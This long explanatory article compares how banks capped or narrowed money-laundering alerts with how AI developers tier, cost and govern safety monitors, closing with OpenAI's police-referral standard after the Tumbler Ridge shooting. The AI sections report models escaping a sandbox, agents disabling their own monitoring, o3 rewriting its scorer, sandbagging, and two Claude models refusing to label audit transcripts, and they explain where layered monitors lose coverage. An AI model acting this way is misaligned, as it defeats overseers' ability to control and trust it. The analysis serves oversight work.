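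The two companies regularly sampled groups below 20. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that some of these groups had high SAR yields, sometimes higher than those of groups at or above the threshold, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers. Bank of America and Merrill left the threshold unchanged until December 2023. They then lowered it and reviewed old groups that had fallen below the previous threshold, and Merrill filed many late SARs. The missed activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions.

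Merrill agreed in June 2026 to pay $7.5 million, without admitting the findings. The SEC gives no motive in its order and doesn't mention staffing, a backlog or a budget, so the case does not prove that Merrill kept the threshold to save money. A cost motive is plausible, since the OCC had found in 2024 that Bank of America put too few resources into its investigations. Slow committees or doubts about the samples could also explain the delay.

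Merrill's samples suggested that it could have filed more SARs without spending more on reviews. Suppose one type of group below the threshold has a yield of 12% and one above it has a yield of 4%. Moving 1,000 reviews from the second type to the first would produce 80 more SARs. A firm that cared only about its review budget could have made that change. But it would have been knowingly ignoring groups that contained reportable activity, so its lawyers might have preferred to lower the threshold and pay for the additional reviews.

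The SEC also used the samples as evidence against Merrill, reasoning that because of them the firm knew or had reason to suspect that some groups below 20 would lead to SARs if investigated. The SEC would have had a harder case against a broker that had never sampled. This gives firms an incentive not to test, which regulators could reduce by penalising a missing test at least as heavily as an ignored one. Firms that stop testing are still exposed, as U.S. Bank was, because their earlier results remain on file.

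### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, pleaded guilty in October 2024 and had saved on alerts mostly by leaving transactions unmonitored. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* describes senior executives who gave priority to a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget was not supposed to grow. The bank added no new alert rules from 2014 to 2022. Its monitor excluded most cheques and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*.

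Coverage was therefore only 8%, and no alert threshold could have closed the gap. People inside the bank knew about it. Employees proposed a rule for domestic ACH payments in 2012, and a senior manager rejected it, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). Spending on compliance stayed roughly flat from 2017 to 2019 while the bank's assets grew, and in 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. FinCEN found that two of the bank's anti-money-laundering officials had listed keeping to the flat cost paradigm as an "accomplishment" in their annual self-assessments. TD Bank neither admits nor denies FinCEN's findings beyond those in its plea agreements.

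Under this budget, TD Bank found it easy to remove alerts but very hard to add them. At one meeting about which countries to treat as high-risk, managers approved only changes that would not increase false alarms. Staff could remove a country that had become safer but could not add one that had become more dangerous. For rules about cash machines, adding every country the bank itself considered high-risk would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%. Managers later called a new scenario "regrettable spend" unless it was absolutely required.

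Some thresholds were also unsuited to what they monitored. After the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, it eventually added these payments to scenarios written for wire transfers. One scenario raised an alert when an account received at least $10,000 in five business days. But Zelle customers could send no more than $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the alert only by sending the 30-day maximum within five business days. The bank expected only a handful of alerts a month from such scenarios, yet it cited them to a regulator as examples of its Zelle monitoring without mentioning the thresholds.

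Another scenario flagged large cash deposits in business accounts. Managers paused it in 2011, supposedly for a short time, and it stayed off for at least a decade. FinCEN links the pause to the bank's failure to detect activity by Da Ying Sze, whose network moved more than $400 million through TD Bank. A disabled rule produces no alerts, so managers would have seen nothing in the bank's routine figures to prompt them to switch it back on.

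In 2023, tests of a replacement system showed how much the old one was missing. Executives saw at least four presentations comparing the two. According to one, the new system would examine $220 billion more in transactions each month. The bank estimated it would need almost three times as many compliance staff. It began to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gaps. It told the regulator that it had always classed ACH payments as low-risk, but later could not find any document supporting this.

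FinCEN found that TD Bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. It fined the bank $1.3 billion and appointed an independent monitor for four years. The bank agreed to pay more than $3 billion across all the cases, according to National Mortgage Professional's *TD Bank Pleads Guilty To Enabling Money Laundering For Criminal Organizations*.

Besides fining TD Bank, the OCC barred it from growing its US assets beyond their September 2024 level until it complies with the order. If the bank misses its deadlines, the OCC can require it to cut those assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% in each later year. The bank also can't pay a dividend until its board certifies in writing that the bank is spending enough to fix its compliance failures. These terms change the incentive that produced the flat budget, because saving on compliance now delays the profits the savings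 were meant to protect.

### Bank of America's frozen benefit accounts

A bank can also save on reviewers by letting software act on its own alerts. During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for California and other states on prepaid debit cards, and many cardholders reported thefts. In the autumn of 2020, the bank replaced its usual investigations of these reports with an automated fraud filter that labeled claims false based on a few simple warning signs. The bank then froze the accounts, so unemployed people who had done nothing wrong could not get their benefits. In July 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank $100 million and the OCC fined it $125 million, and they ordered it to compensate customers.

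There was real fraud to stop, since criminals had taken large sums from these benefit programmes. The bank's mistake was to treat a reason to investigate as a reason to freeze. If *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the loss that a freeze prevents and *h* the harm of freezing an innocent person's account, the bank should freeze an account only when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or

*p* > *h*/(*h* + *L*).

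Suppose that *h* and *L* are both $2,000 and a review costs $5. A review is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.25%, but an immediate freeze is worthwhile only if it is above 50%. Between those two values, the bank should pay someone to review the account. A bank that has cut its reviewers has to choose between ignoring those accounts, as U.S. Bank did with its alerts, and freezing them.

### Five kinds of failure

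The failures that held alerts down fall into five kinds. In each, the figures that managers ordinarily see could look normal.

| Failure | Where it happened | What the ordinary figures would show |
|---|---|---|
| Alert cap | U.S. Bank, ING | A steady number of alerts, however much crime there is |
| Threshold frozen against evidence | U.S. Bank, Merrill Lynch | A normal yield above the threshold |
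| Narrowed coverage | TD Bank, U.S. Bank | Normal results on the activity still monitored |
| Abandoned test | U.S. Bank | No new evidence of missed reports |
| Misled examiner | U.S. Bank | Fewer objections from the regulator |

ING also belongs near the fourth row, although it did not abandon a test, because it had never run one. TD Bank gave its regulator wrong or incomplete information, but FinCEN does not establish that the bank meant to deceive.

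U.S. Bank appears in every row of the table. Its narrowed coverage left out Western Union money transfers made at its branches by people who were not its customers. In 2012, the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers, worth $582 million, and about half came from non-customers. When branch staff reported suspected money laundering in the non-customers' transfers, nobody in the responsible department investigated until June 2013.

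At U.S. Bank, most of the failures also followed from one another. The cap on alerts caused missed reports, and the bank's tests found them. Because the bank would not pay for more investigators, the test results became a liability, so it stopped the tests and then had to hide why. An honest employee could have broken this sequence at several points, and some tried, but they had no way to get the money or to reach someone outside the chain of command who could insist on it.

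### What enforcement records leave out

These cases can't show how common the practice is, because they include only banks that authorities caught and chose to pursue in public. If an examiner privately persuades a bank to remove a cap, outsiders may never hear of it. FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for the same thing before it penalised U.S. Bank, so U.S. Bank was not the only one, but nobody has published a count of banks that looked for caps and found none. Chance also played a part in discovery. The OCC uncovered U.S. Bank's caps after it assigned an examiner who used to work there, and ING came under investigation because of its customers' crimes. Other banks may have similar caps that nobody has discovered, or these may be unusually bad cases.

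The records also don't show how much crime better thresholds would have stopped. The look-back at U.S. Bank counted reports, and the $719 million was the value of the transactions in them, which nobody proved to be criminal. A bank under an OCC order also has a strong incentive to report anything doubtful. If law enforcement followed up the 2,121 SARs at 4%, the median rate among the large banks that kept track, there would have been about 85 inquiries. Some of those might have been important, but an inquiry may not lead to a conviction, and a launderer who loses one account may open another elsewhere.

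The Sze case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a threshold. TD Bank's paused scenario might have flagged his network's cash. But branch employees had noticed the cash without software, and had reported that two members of the network were working together. The bank filed a SAR that failed to explain this clearly, and a manager told the branch that it need not report the same people again for six months. Sze also gave bank employees gift cards worth at least $57,000. An alert from the paused scenario might have reached a more careful investigator and ended the scheme years earlier, or it might have sat in the backlog.

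## How AI safety monitors decide what to escalate, and what that costs

At TD Bank, alerts went to staff and waited when there were too few people to review them. AI companies put other AI models between the monitor and the staff so that these models can close most alerts before anyone reads them. Each model applies its own threshold and costs money to run, so a company can save money at several points instead of one.

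### The layers in OpenAI's system

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI described its internal monitoring system as four automated layers followed by a human response. Layers 0 to 3 are activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

Probes work on a model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers that it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that turns those numbers into a score. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from a company that sells tools for studying the inside of models, gives a simple recipe for finding something to score. Take the average activations for examples in which a model cheats on a task, and subtract the average for examples in which it doesn't. If **w** is this difference and **h** is the activations for a new token, then

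score = **w** · **h**

measures how strongly the model's activity points towards cheating. Probes are cheap because the model has already computed **h** in the course of its work. OpenAI's classifiers sample every token, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A reviewing model costs more because it has to read. The version of the system that OpenAI announced in August relied mainly on a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. An investigating agent can also take actions, such as opening the files that the suspect agent changed. In the August version, an automated investigator received whatever the classifiers flagged as suspicious and could page the safety, security and research teams. So each layer passes fewer cases to the next, where each case costs more to examine.

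A hypothetical example shows how the costs and losses add up. A company runs a million agent sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. Each of the monitor's four layers passes on 95% of the harmful sessions it receives. The first layer, the probes, also passes on 2% of harmless sessions, and the next three pass on 5%, 10% and 20% of the harmless sessions they receive.

| Stage | Sessions examined per day | Cost per session | Cost per day | Harmful sessions passed on |
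|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 | 95 |
| Reviewing model | 20,093 | $0.05 | $1,000 | 90 |
| Investigating agent | 1,090 | $2 | $2,200 | 86 |
| Automated investigation | 186 | $20 | $3,700 | 81 |
| Staff | 101 | $100 | $10,100 | – |

The company could truthfully claim 95% recall for each of the four layers, even though about 19 of the 100 harmful sessions never reach its staff, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. Fewer sessions would be lost if the layers tended to miss the same ones, because their misses would overlap.

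Suppose the company raises the threshold on its probes, so that they flag 80% of harmful sessions and 0.5% of harmless ones. Every later layer then has fewer sessions to check, and the daily cost falls from about $18,000 to $11,200. Staff receive 69 harmful sessions instead of 81, so the company saves about $530 for each harmful session that no longer reaches them. But the share of their cases that are really harmful rises from 80% to 93%, so the staff, who are best placed to object to the new threshold, would probably think the monitor had improved.

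### Sampling what the probes don't flag

Under the original setting, the probes miss five harmful sessions a day, and no later layer checks them. A company can estimate this number by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the reviewing model, much as banks do in below-the-line testing. If it samples 5%, the reviewing model gets about 49,000 extra sessions a day, more than twice as many as the probes send it. On average, the sample includes one missed harmful session every four days.

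After a month, the company might have found seven misses in the sample, which implies 140 in total, with a 95% interval from about 56 to 290. That is precise enough to notice if the probes were missing 1,000. The sample costs about $17,000 a day, partly because the reviewing model wrongly passes on about 2,450 of the sampled sessions daily. Clearing them through the later layers and the staff costs nearly as much as the rest of the system put together. A manager looking for savings would quickly notice the expense. Sampling 0.5% would cost a tenth as much, but the company would need ten months to collect the same evidence.

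Unlike a bank's test, in which investigators read the sampled events themselves, this one has a model read them first, so the estimate leaves out any harm the model misses. Staff would have to read part of the sample directly to find out how much harm that is.

OpenAI lists three ways of checking its system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat it. The audits are the closest to below-the-line testing, if they include activity that no layer has flagged. Simulated attacks can measure recall for harms too rare to appear in any affordable sample, but only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

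### Internal use and customers' use

These layers monitor OpenAI's own use of its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three settings. In research, sandboxes contain the models. In internal deployment, the company monitors behaviour closely. In external deployment, it also has to deal with customers who misuse a model. The October description also treats customers' use of GPT-6 Astra separately. A figure for one of these settings doesn't automatically apply to another.

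At OpenAI, monitoring coverage has been a larger problem than alert thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No monitor was running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. That low estimate had therefore left the model unmonitored, so there was no alert threshold to apply.

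*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks in July and August when two outside researchers could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's settings. One was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the strongest models was eligible for monitoring, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). If the monitor caught 80% of the harm in eligible traffic, and harm were equally common in the rest, it would catch 60% to 75% of all harm.

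For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 99.2% of internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. But a fault left about 10% of that eligible traffic unmonitored from May to July, so actual coverage in those months was about 89%. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the fault, and they fixed it during the review. Training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, weren't monitored at all when the review began.

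OpenAI has since widened its monitoring coverage, announcing the changes on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate these changes. Monitoring became mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It also covered Astra in use, though The Next Web's two reports disagree on whether this meant all use or only use with tools.

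### A fifth more computing

The wider monitoring requires extra compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference is the computing a model uses when it runs. If a company spends $1 million running the models it monitors, it spends about $200,000 more on monitoring them, or about one-sixth of the total.

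OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overhead for the whole company could be far lower than 20%. If the monitors covered a quarter of its computing, the overall overhead would be 5%. A spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers. The 20% figure therefore does not show what it costs to monitor customers' traffic.

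A higher threshold cuts most of a bank's monitoring bill, but if the first layer of an AI safety monitor examines every token, that layer costs the same however many alerts it raises. The higher threshold saves money only on the later layers. To save on the first layer, a company has to exempt some activity from monitoring, as TD Bank did, or find a cheaper way to examine it.

Cheaper monitors are not necessarily worse. Goodfire calls review by a second language model slow and "prohibitively expensive", and reports that its probes caught some cheating that models reading the chain of thought had missed. Goodfire has an interest in selling probes, but the two methods use different evidence. Pachocki has also said that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. If so, a company that dropped either method to save money would miss some problems that the other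 could not detect.

### Thirty minutes to clear a flag

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the run stops. The Next Web describes the two limits as a single 30-minute window, but if staff have a separate 30 minutes after the alert, a harmful run could continue for about an hour.

That's slow compared with a filter that blocks an answer before the user sees it, and an agent can do a lot in an hour. But if OpenAI has too few reviewers, its rule means that unread alerts stop the company's own work, whereas unread alerts at U.S. Bank had no immediate consequences for the bank. A research team whose run is stopped will want to know why nobody was available to read the alert.

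The rule also makes false alarms much more expensive. Suppose a training run costs $50,000 an hour, one false flag in ten stops it for two hours, and a review costs $100. Each false flag then costs about $10,100 on average, and the probability at which a review is worthwhile, *c*/*L*, rises about a hundredfold. A company could respond by hiring enough people to clear flags quickly, or it could raise the threshold. Its staff might also become more willing to call a flag false as the deadline approaches. A record of how long each flag took to clear, and how many cleared flags later proved correct, would help distinguish a quick team from a careless one.

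Training delays in August added to the burden of computing and stopped runs. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and pointed to a 186-page risk report.

### Monitors for customers' misuse

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also put probes first in the monitors that look for customers trying to misuse a model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares papers from the two companies. In both designs, a probe scores the traffic and a language model examines what the probe flags as suspicious. Three large developers therefore save compute in much the same way, by running the language model only on traffic that a less demanding test has selected.

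The designs give the probe different inputs. Google DeepMind's monitor scores only the user's request, using activations from one middle layer of the network. Anthropic's scores the request and the answer together, using activations from all layers. A monitor that reads only requests can act before the model writes anything, but it can't catch a request that looks innocent and produces a dangerous answer.

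The two papers also deal with different harms, so their results aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's probes are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did well when testers attacked them. Google DeepMind worked on cyberattacks, where attack is harder to tell from defence, and known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method it tried. Neither monitor was designed to detect a model that misbehaves on its own.

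OpenAI has tried using AI judges to review past ChatGPT conversations where users' settings allowed it. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had the judges look for signs that the user was becoming upset, then consider whether the model was to blame. In one case, ChatGPT had written code that deleted whole rows of a user's spreadsheet, although the request was ambiguous and there was no backup.

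Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Worsening mood is therefore a useful guide to where to look, but a poor way to decide which conversations to skip. If a tenth of conversations worsened, a company that read only those in detail would avoid nine-tenths of the detailed reading but miss about 82% of the violations. Those misses would matter less for Sheahan's purpose, which was to find unknown kinds of failure, because a few good examples of each are enough.

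Sheahan also found that better models made better judges. GPT-5 scored higher than the older o3, and o3 higher than o1, on a measure that combines precision and recall. A company that saved money by using an older model as its reviewer would therefore expect more errors. Misbehaviour was deliberately made more common in Sheahan's test set than in real traffic, so the judges' precision would be lower in practice.

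### How well AI auditors read transcripts

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested a reviewing model against answers that people had already established. They used transcripts that METR had collected of AI agents working on its benchmark tasks. In October 2025, METR had human reviewers label some of these transcripts for misbehaviour, including reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, where it hides how capable it is. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass.

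The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had originally tested, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. A company that upgraded its reviewing model without checking for such refusals could accidentally lose coverage.

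Hall and Thompson found that, at a fixed false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% on sandbagging. The sandbagging result is a less certain guide to real cases because most of those transcripts came from agents that researchers had told to sabotage their tasks, with the instructions later removed from the transcripts.

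Because harm is usually rare, a 5% false positive rate is far too high for most monitoring. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's investigation of its recent security incidents involved 481 million transcripts. At a 5% rate, a monitor would raise about 24 million false alarms on that many transcripts, assuming nearly all were harmless. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate would achieve even that ratio only if about 3.3% of transcripts contained misbehaviour.

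Misbehaviour is far more common in some settings. Goodfire found that three capable open-weight models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three common benchmarks. At those rates, at least 95% of the flags raised by an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate would be correct. A company may therefore need a much higher threshold for its customers' traffic than for its training runs, or an additional layer of monitoring for the customer traffic.

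Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can tolerate individual mistakes if their rates are known. If *q* is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, *r* its recall and *f* its false positive rate, then the share that are really bad is

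*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 6.5% of transcripts, we can infer, without reading any of them, that 2% are bad.

This works less well for rare harms. Suppose that one transcript in a thousand is bad and that the false positive rate is 5.1% rather than the assumed 5%. The formula then gives about 0.23%, more than twice the true 0.1%, because of an error too small for most tests to detect. So Hall and Thompson's conclusion is sound for cheating on benchmarks, but much weaker for the rare harms that a company would most want to know about. Having people check a random sample of the flags would help considerably.

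Investigating a serious incident costs far more than a routine review. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, or at most about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The break-in also left 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board the agents had used. METR still warned that its AI analysts might have made errors it hadn't caught, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. If a reviewing model and an investigating agent share this habit, the agent will tend to repeat the model's mistakes, and the company will get less than it expects from paying for both.

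### Where money enters, and which figures are missing

A company can save money at every stage of a layered system, usually without changing the alert threshold on record.

| Stage | A way to save | Figure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Exempt some models or uses | Share of activity examined |
| Probes | Raise the threshold | Recall of the whole system |
| Sampling | Sample less unflagged activity | Size of the sample and harm found in it |
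| Reviewing model | Use a smaller or older model | Recall before and after the change |
| Investigation | Limit the number of cases per day | Cases closed or delayed by the limit |
| Staff | Hire fewer people | Alerts per reviewer and time to clear them |

Few of these figures are public. The Next Web wrote in August that the 20% overhead was the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to. Its reports on the announcement don't include the alert threshold, the recall, or the number of alerts or reviewers. Rein and Kaufman's coverage estimates come from a 61-page internal report they shared with OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

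Published recall figures can also cover only part of a system. In early 2026, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged simulated attacks by its own agents, but not how many of the flagged attacks the later filters passed on to a human reviewer. In the invented example above, those two figures are 95% and 81%. OpenAI reported at that time that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. Employees probably notice the more obvious cases, so this comparison has the same flaw as a bank testing its threshold against its own past reports.

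Without such figures, even a drop in flags is hard to interpret. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports, from OpenAI's own document on the model, that Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists these simulations among OpenAI's methods, alongside monitoring of training and internal use. Astra may misbehave half as often, or the monitor may miss more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's document says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and a fall in the monitor's recall from 80% to 40% would halve the number of true flags with no change in behaviour. An outsider would need the monitor's recall on each model to choose between the two explanations.

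Companies have a good reason to keep their alert thresholds secret, because a user or a capable agent could stay just below a published one, as money launderers do. They have much less reason to hide the number of alerts, the share of activity examined or the size of the review team, since an attacker would learn very little from these figures. At U.S. Bank, the monthly alert totals alone would have given an outsider reason to ask whether alerts were capped.

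## Who sets AI monitor thresholds today, and under what duties

AI developers publish who decides whether to launch a model, but they publish much less about who may change a monitor's alert threshold after launch. The new AI laws mostly let developers choose who may do so.

### Inside a developer

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides whether to launch a model under its own rules for the most severe risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reads one report on what the model can do and another on whether its safeguards are strong enough. The group then recommends a course of action, such as approving the launch or asking for stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

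A monitor is one of those safeguards, so the group could ask for a lower alert threshold before a launch. The group's role after launch is less clear. OpenAI promises to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, but a manager who raises a threshold to save money also reduces that evidence, because reviewers don't see the additional cases the monitor misses.

OpenAI may also loosen its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions do not apply to an ordinary cut to the review budget.

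In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework includes a procedure for changing its own text. The Safety Advisory Group, executives and several named officers, including the chief compliance officer, may propose a change. The legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

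This procedure doesn't cover monitor settings. The framework lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among the company's tools, but gives no figures for them and names no one responsible for their thresholds. A manager could raise a threshold until the number of alerts halved without making any statement in the framework false, so there would be nothing to publish. The framework often uses the word "threshold", but for how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

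In the framework, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If the reasoning depends on a monitor that catches 90% of harmful events, a fall to 60% should be one of those conditions. Anyone who wanted to raise the alert threshold that far would then have to reopen the launch decision. However, OpenAI does not commit to recording conditions that specific.

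Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy came somewhat closer. It made a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for carrying out the policy, including allocating enough resources. For models that needed stronger protection against misuse, it also required the company to state in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working acceptably, and to review their performance regularly. A company that did this well would notice if a new threshold let too much misuse through, even if the officer had never approved the threshold.

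At most developers, the staff who run a monitor probably choose its threshold, within a budget that someone else sets. AI agents may also be able to change it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Filters that customers can change

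A company that builds a product on another company's model often receives a filter whose threshold it can adjust. Microsoft and Google document these settings publicly. The table shows how two of their services worked in late 2025.

| | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold applies to | How severe the content is | How likely the content is to be unsafe |
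| Default | Blocks medium and high severity | Off for newer models |
| Changes a customer can make alone | Block low severity too, or block only high | Any level, including off |
| Changes that need approval | Turning the filter off, or having it label content without blocking | None in advance, though Google may review apps with looser settings |

Both services let the customer choose a separate level for each category of harm, such as hate speech or sexual content. Google also blocks some material, including content that endangers children, whatever the customer chooses. Microsoft monitors for abuse separately from the filter. Its staff may read customers' traffic as part of that monitoring, but customers can apply for an exemption from this review.

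The cost rule multiplies the probability of harm by the loss. Microsoft's scale measures the size of the harm, while Google's measures its probability. A Google customer who blocks only "high" content will therefore stop text that is certainly an insult but let through a passage with a moderate chance of being much more harmful. A customer who has considered this problem can partly correct for it by setting a stricter level for dangerous content than for harassment.

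Defaults matter because many customers never change them. Microsoft's customers have to act to reduce their protection and have to ask before removing it altogether. Google's adjustable filters are off by default on its newer models, so customers have to turn them on. A start-up that never opens the settings page therefore accepts Google's judgement about harm to the start-up's own users. Google can reasonably reply that its newer models refuse many harmful requests without a filter, and that filters block a lot of innocent text.

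Customers also have a motive to loosen the filter, because a paying user whose answer is blocked complains, while the victim of a missed harm may not know which product was involved. An engineer with the right access can change the level in a menu or a line of code, and the customer decides whether a risk officer has to agree. Microsoft requires approval only for turning the filter off entirely.

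### Deciding when to tell the police

OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account is unusually well documented because Canadian ministers demanded an explanation and the victims' families have sued. The dispute is over the last threshold in the process, at which the company reports a user to the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company had handled a user's account (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people: her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at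 a nearby secondary school, according to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean lawyer's column on the case (Jung, 2026).

*Suspect in Tumbler Ridge school shooting described violent scenarios to ChatGPT*, which repeats reporting by The Verge, says that several OpenAI employees saw the suspect's descriptions of gun violence as a possible precursor to real violence. They urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities, but the leaders declined.

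The parties dispute which OpenAI leaders declined to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to do so. OpenAI denies this, and no court has ruled on it yet. If the plaintiffs are right, a better-written standard would not have been enough, because people outside the safety team could decide how to apply it. If OpenAI is right, its reviewers followed a standard that the company now accepts was too strict for this case.

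#### How the standard changed

Reviewers previously looked for signs of planning. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped to refine the criteria, and some now advise on difficult cases. OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

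OpenAI made this change itself, and O'Leary does not name the person who approved it. No law required it, though political pressure affected what followed. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reported that Canadian politicians had summoned the company's leaders, and OpenAI promised in the letter to keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government.

OpenAI told The Verge that the account had not posed an "imminent and credible risk" of harm, and in late 2026 the company still described its standard in almost the same words. An outsider comparing the two statements would conclude that nothing had changed, although the same account would now get the opposite decision. The public can learn little from a published standard without examples of how reviewers apply it.

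O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the attack. If the looser criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI already had a file on a banned user who met them. A bank that finds its threshold was too high may have to review what it missed, as U.S. Bank and Merrill Lynch did. O'Leary mentions no similar review at OpenAI, though it would have taken little effort because staff had already read the accounts that narrowly missed the old standard.

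A lower standard for reporting would not have fixed OpenAI's failure to detect the attacker's second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered after the police released her name. O'Leary promised to improve the system for catching returning users, which had missed the account, and committed the company to "periodically assessing the thresholds" that its software uses to detect possible violence. This is a rare public promise about alert thresholds, but it doesn't specify how often OpenAI will assess them, who will do it or whether anyone outside the company will see the result.

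OpenAI disclosed more than 200 police referrals in one quarter without giving a breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted, but the company plans regular reports from early 2027, according to Rijo. If those reports also gave the number of cases that reviewers considered and rejected, outsiders could see whether the referral standard was changing.

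#### The privacy objection

A lower standard means the police hear about more people who would never have hurt anyone. O'Leary weighed preventing violence against the privacy of "the vast majority" of users. The earlier rule for freezing bank accounts shows how the two trade off. If *p* is the probability that a user will attack, *L* the loss that a report averts and *h* the harm of reporting an innocent person, the company should report the user when *p* > *h*/(*h* + *L*).

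Suppose a report has a one in ten chance of preventing an attack that would kill eight people, and that each life is worth $10 million. *L* is then $8 million. If a police visit does an innocent user $20,000 of harm, the company should report anyone with more than about a 0.25% chance of attacking. At that cut-off, the police would visit 400 harmless people for each attacker.

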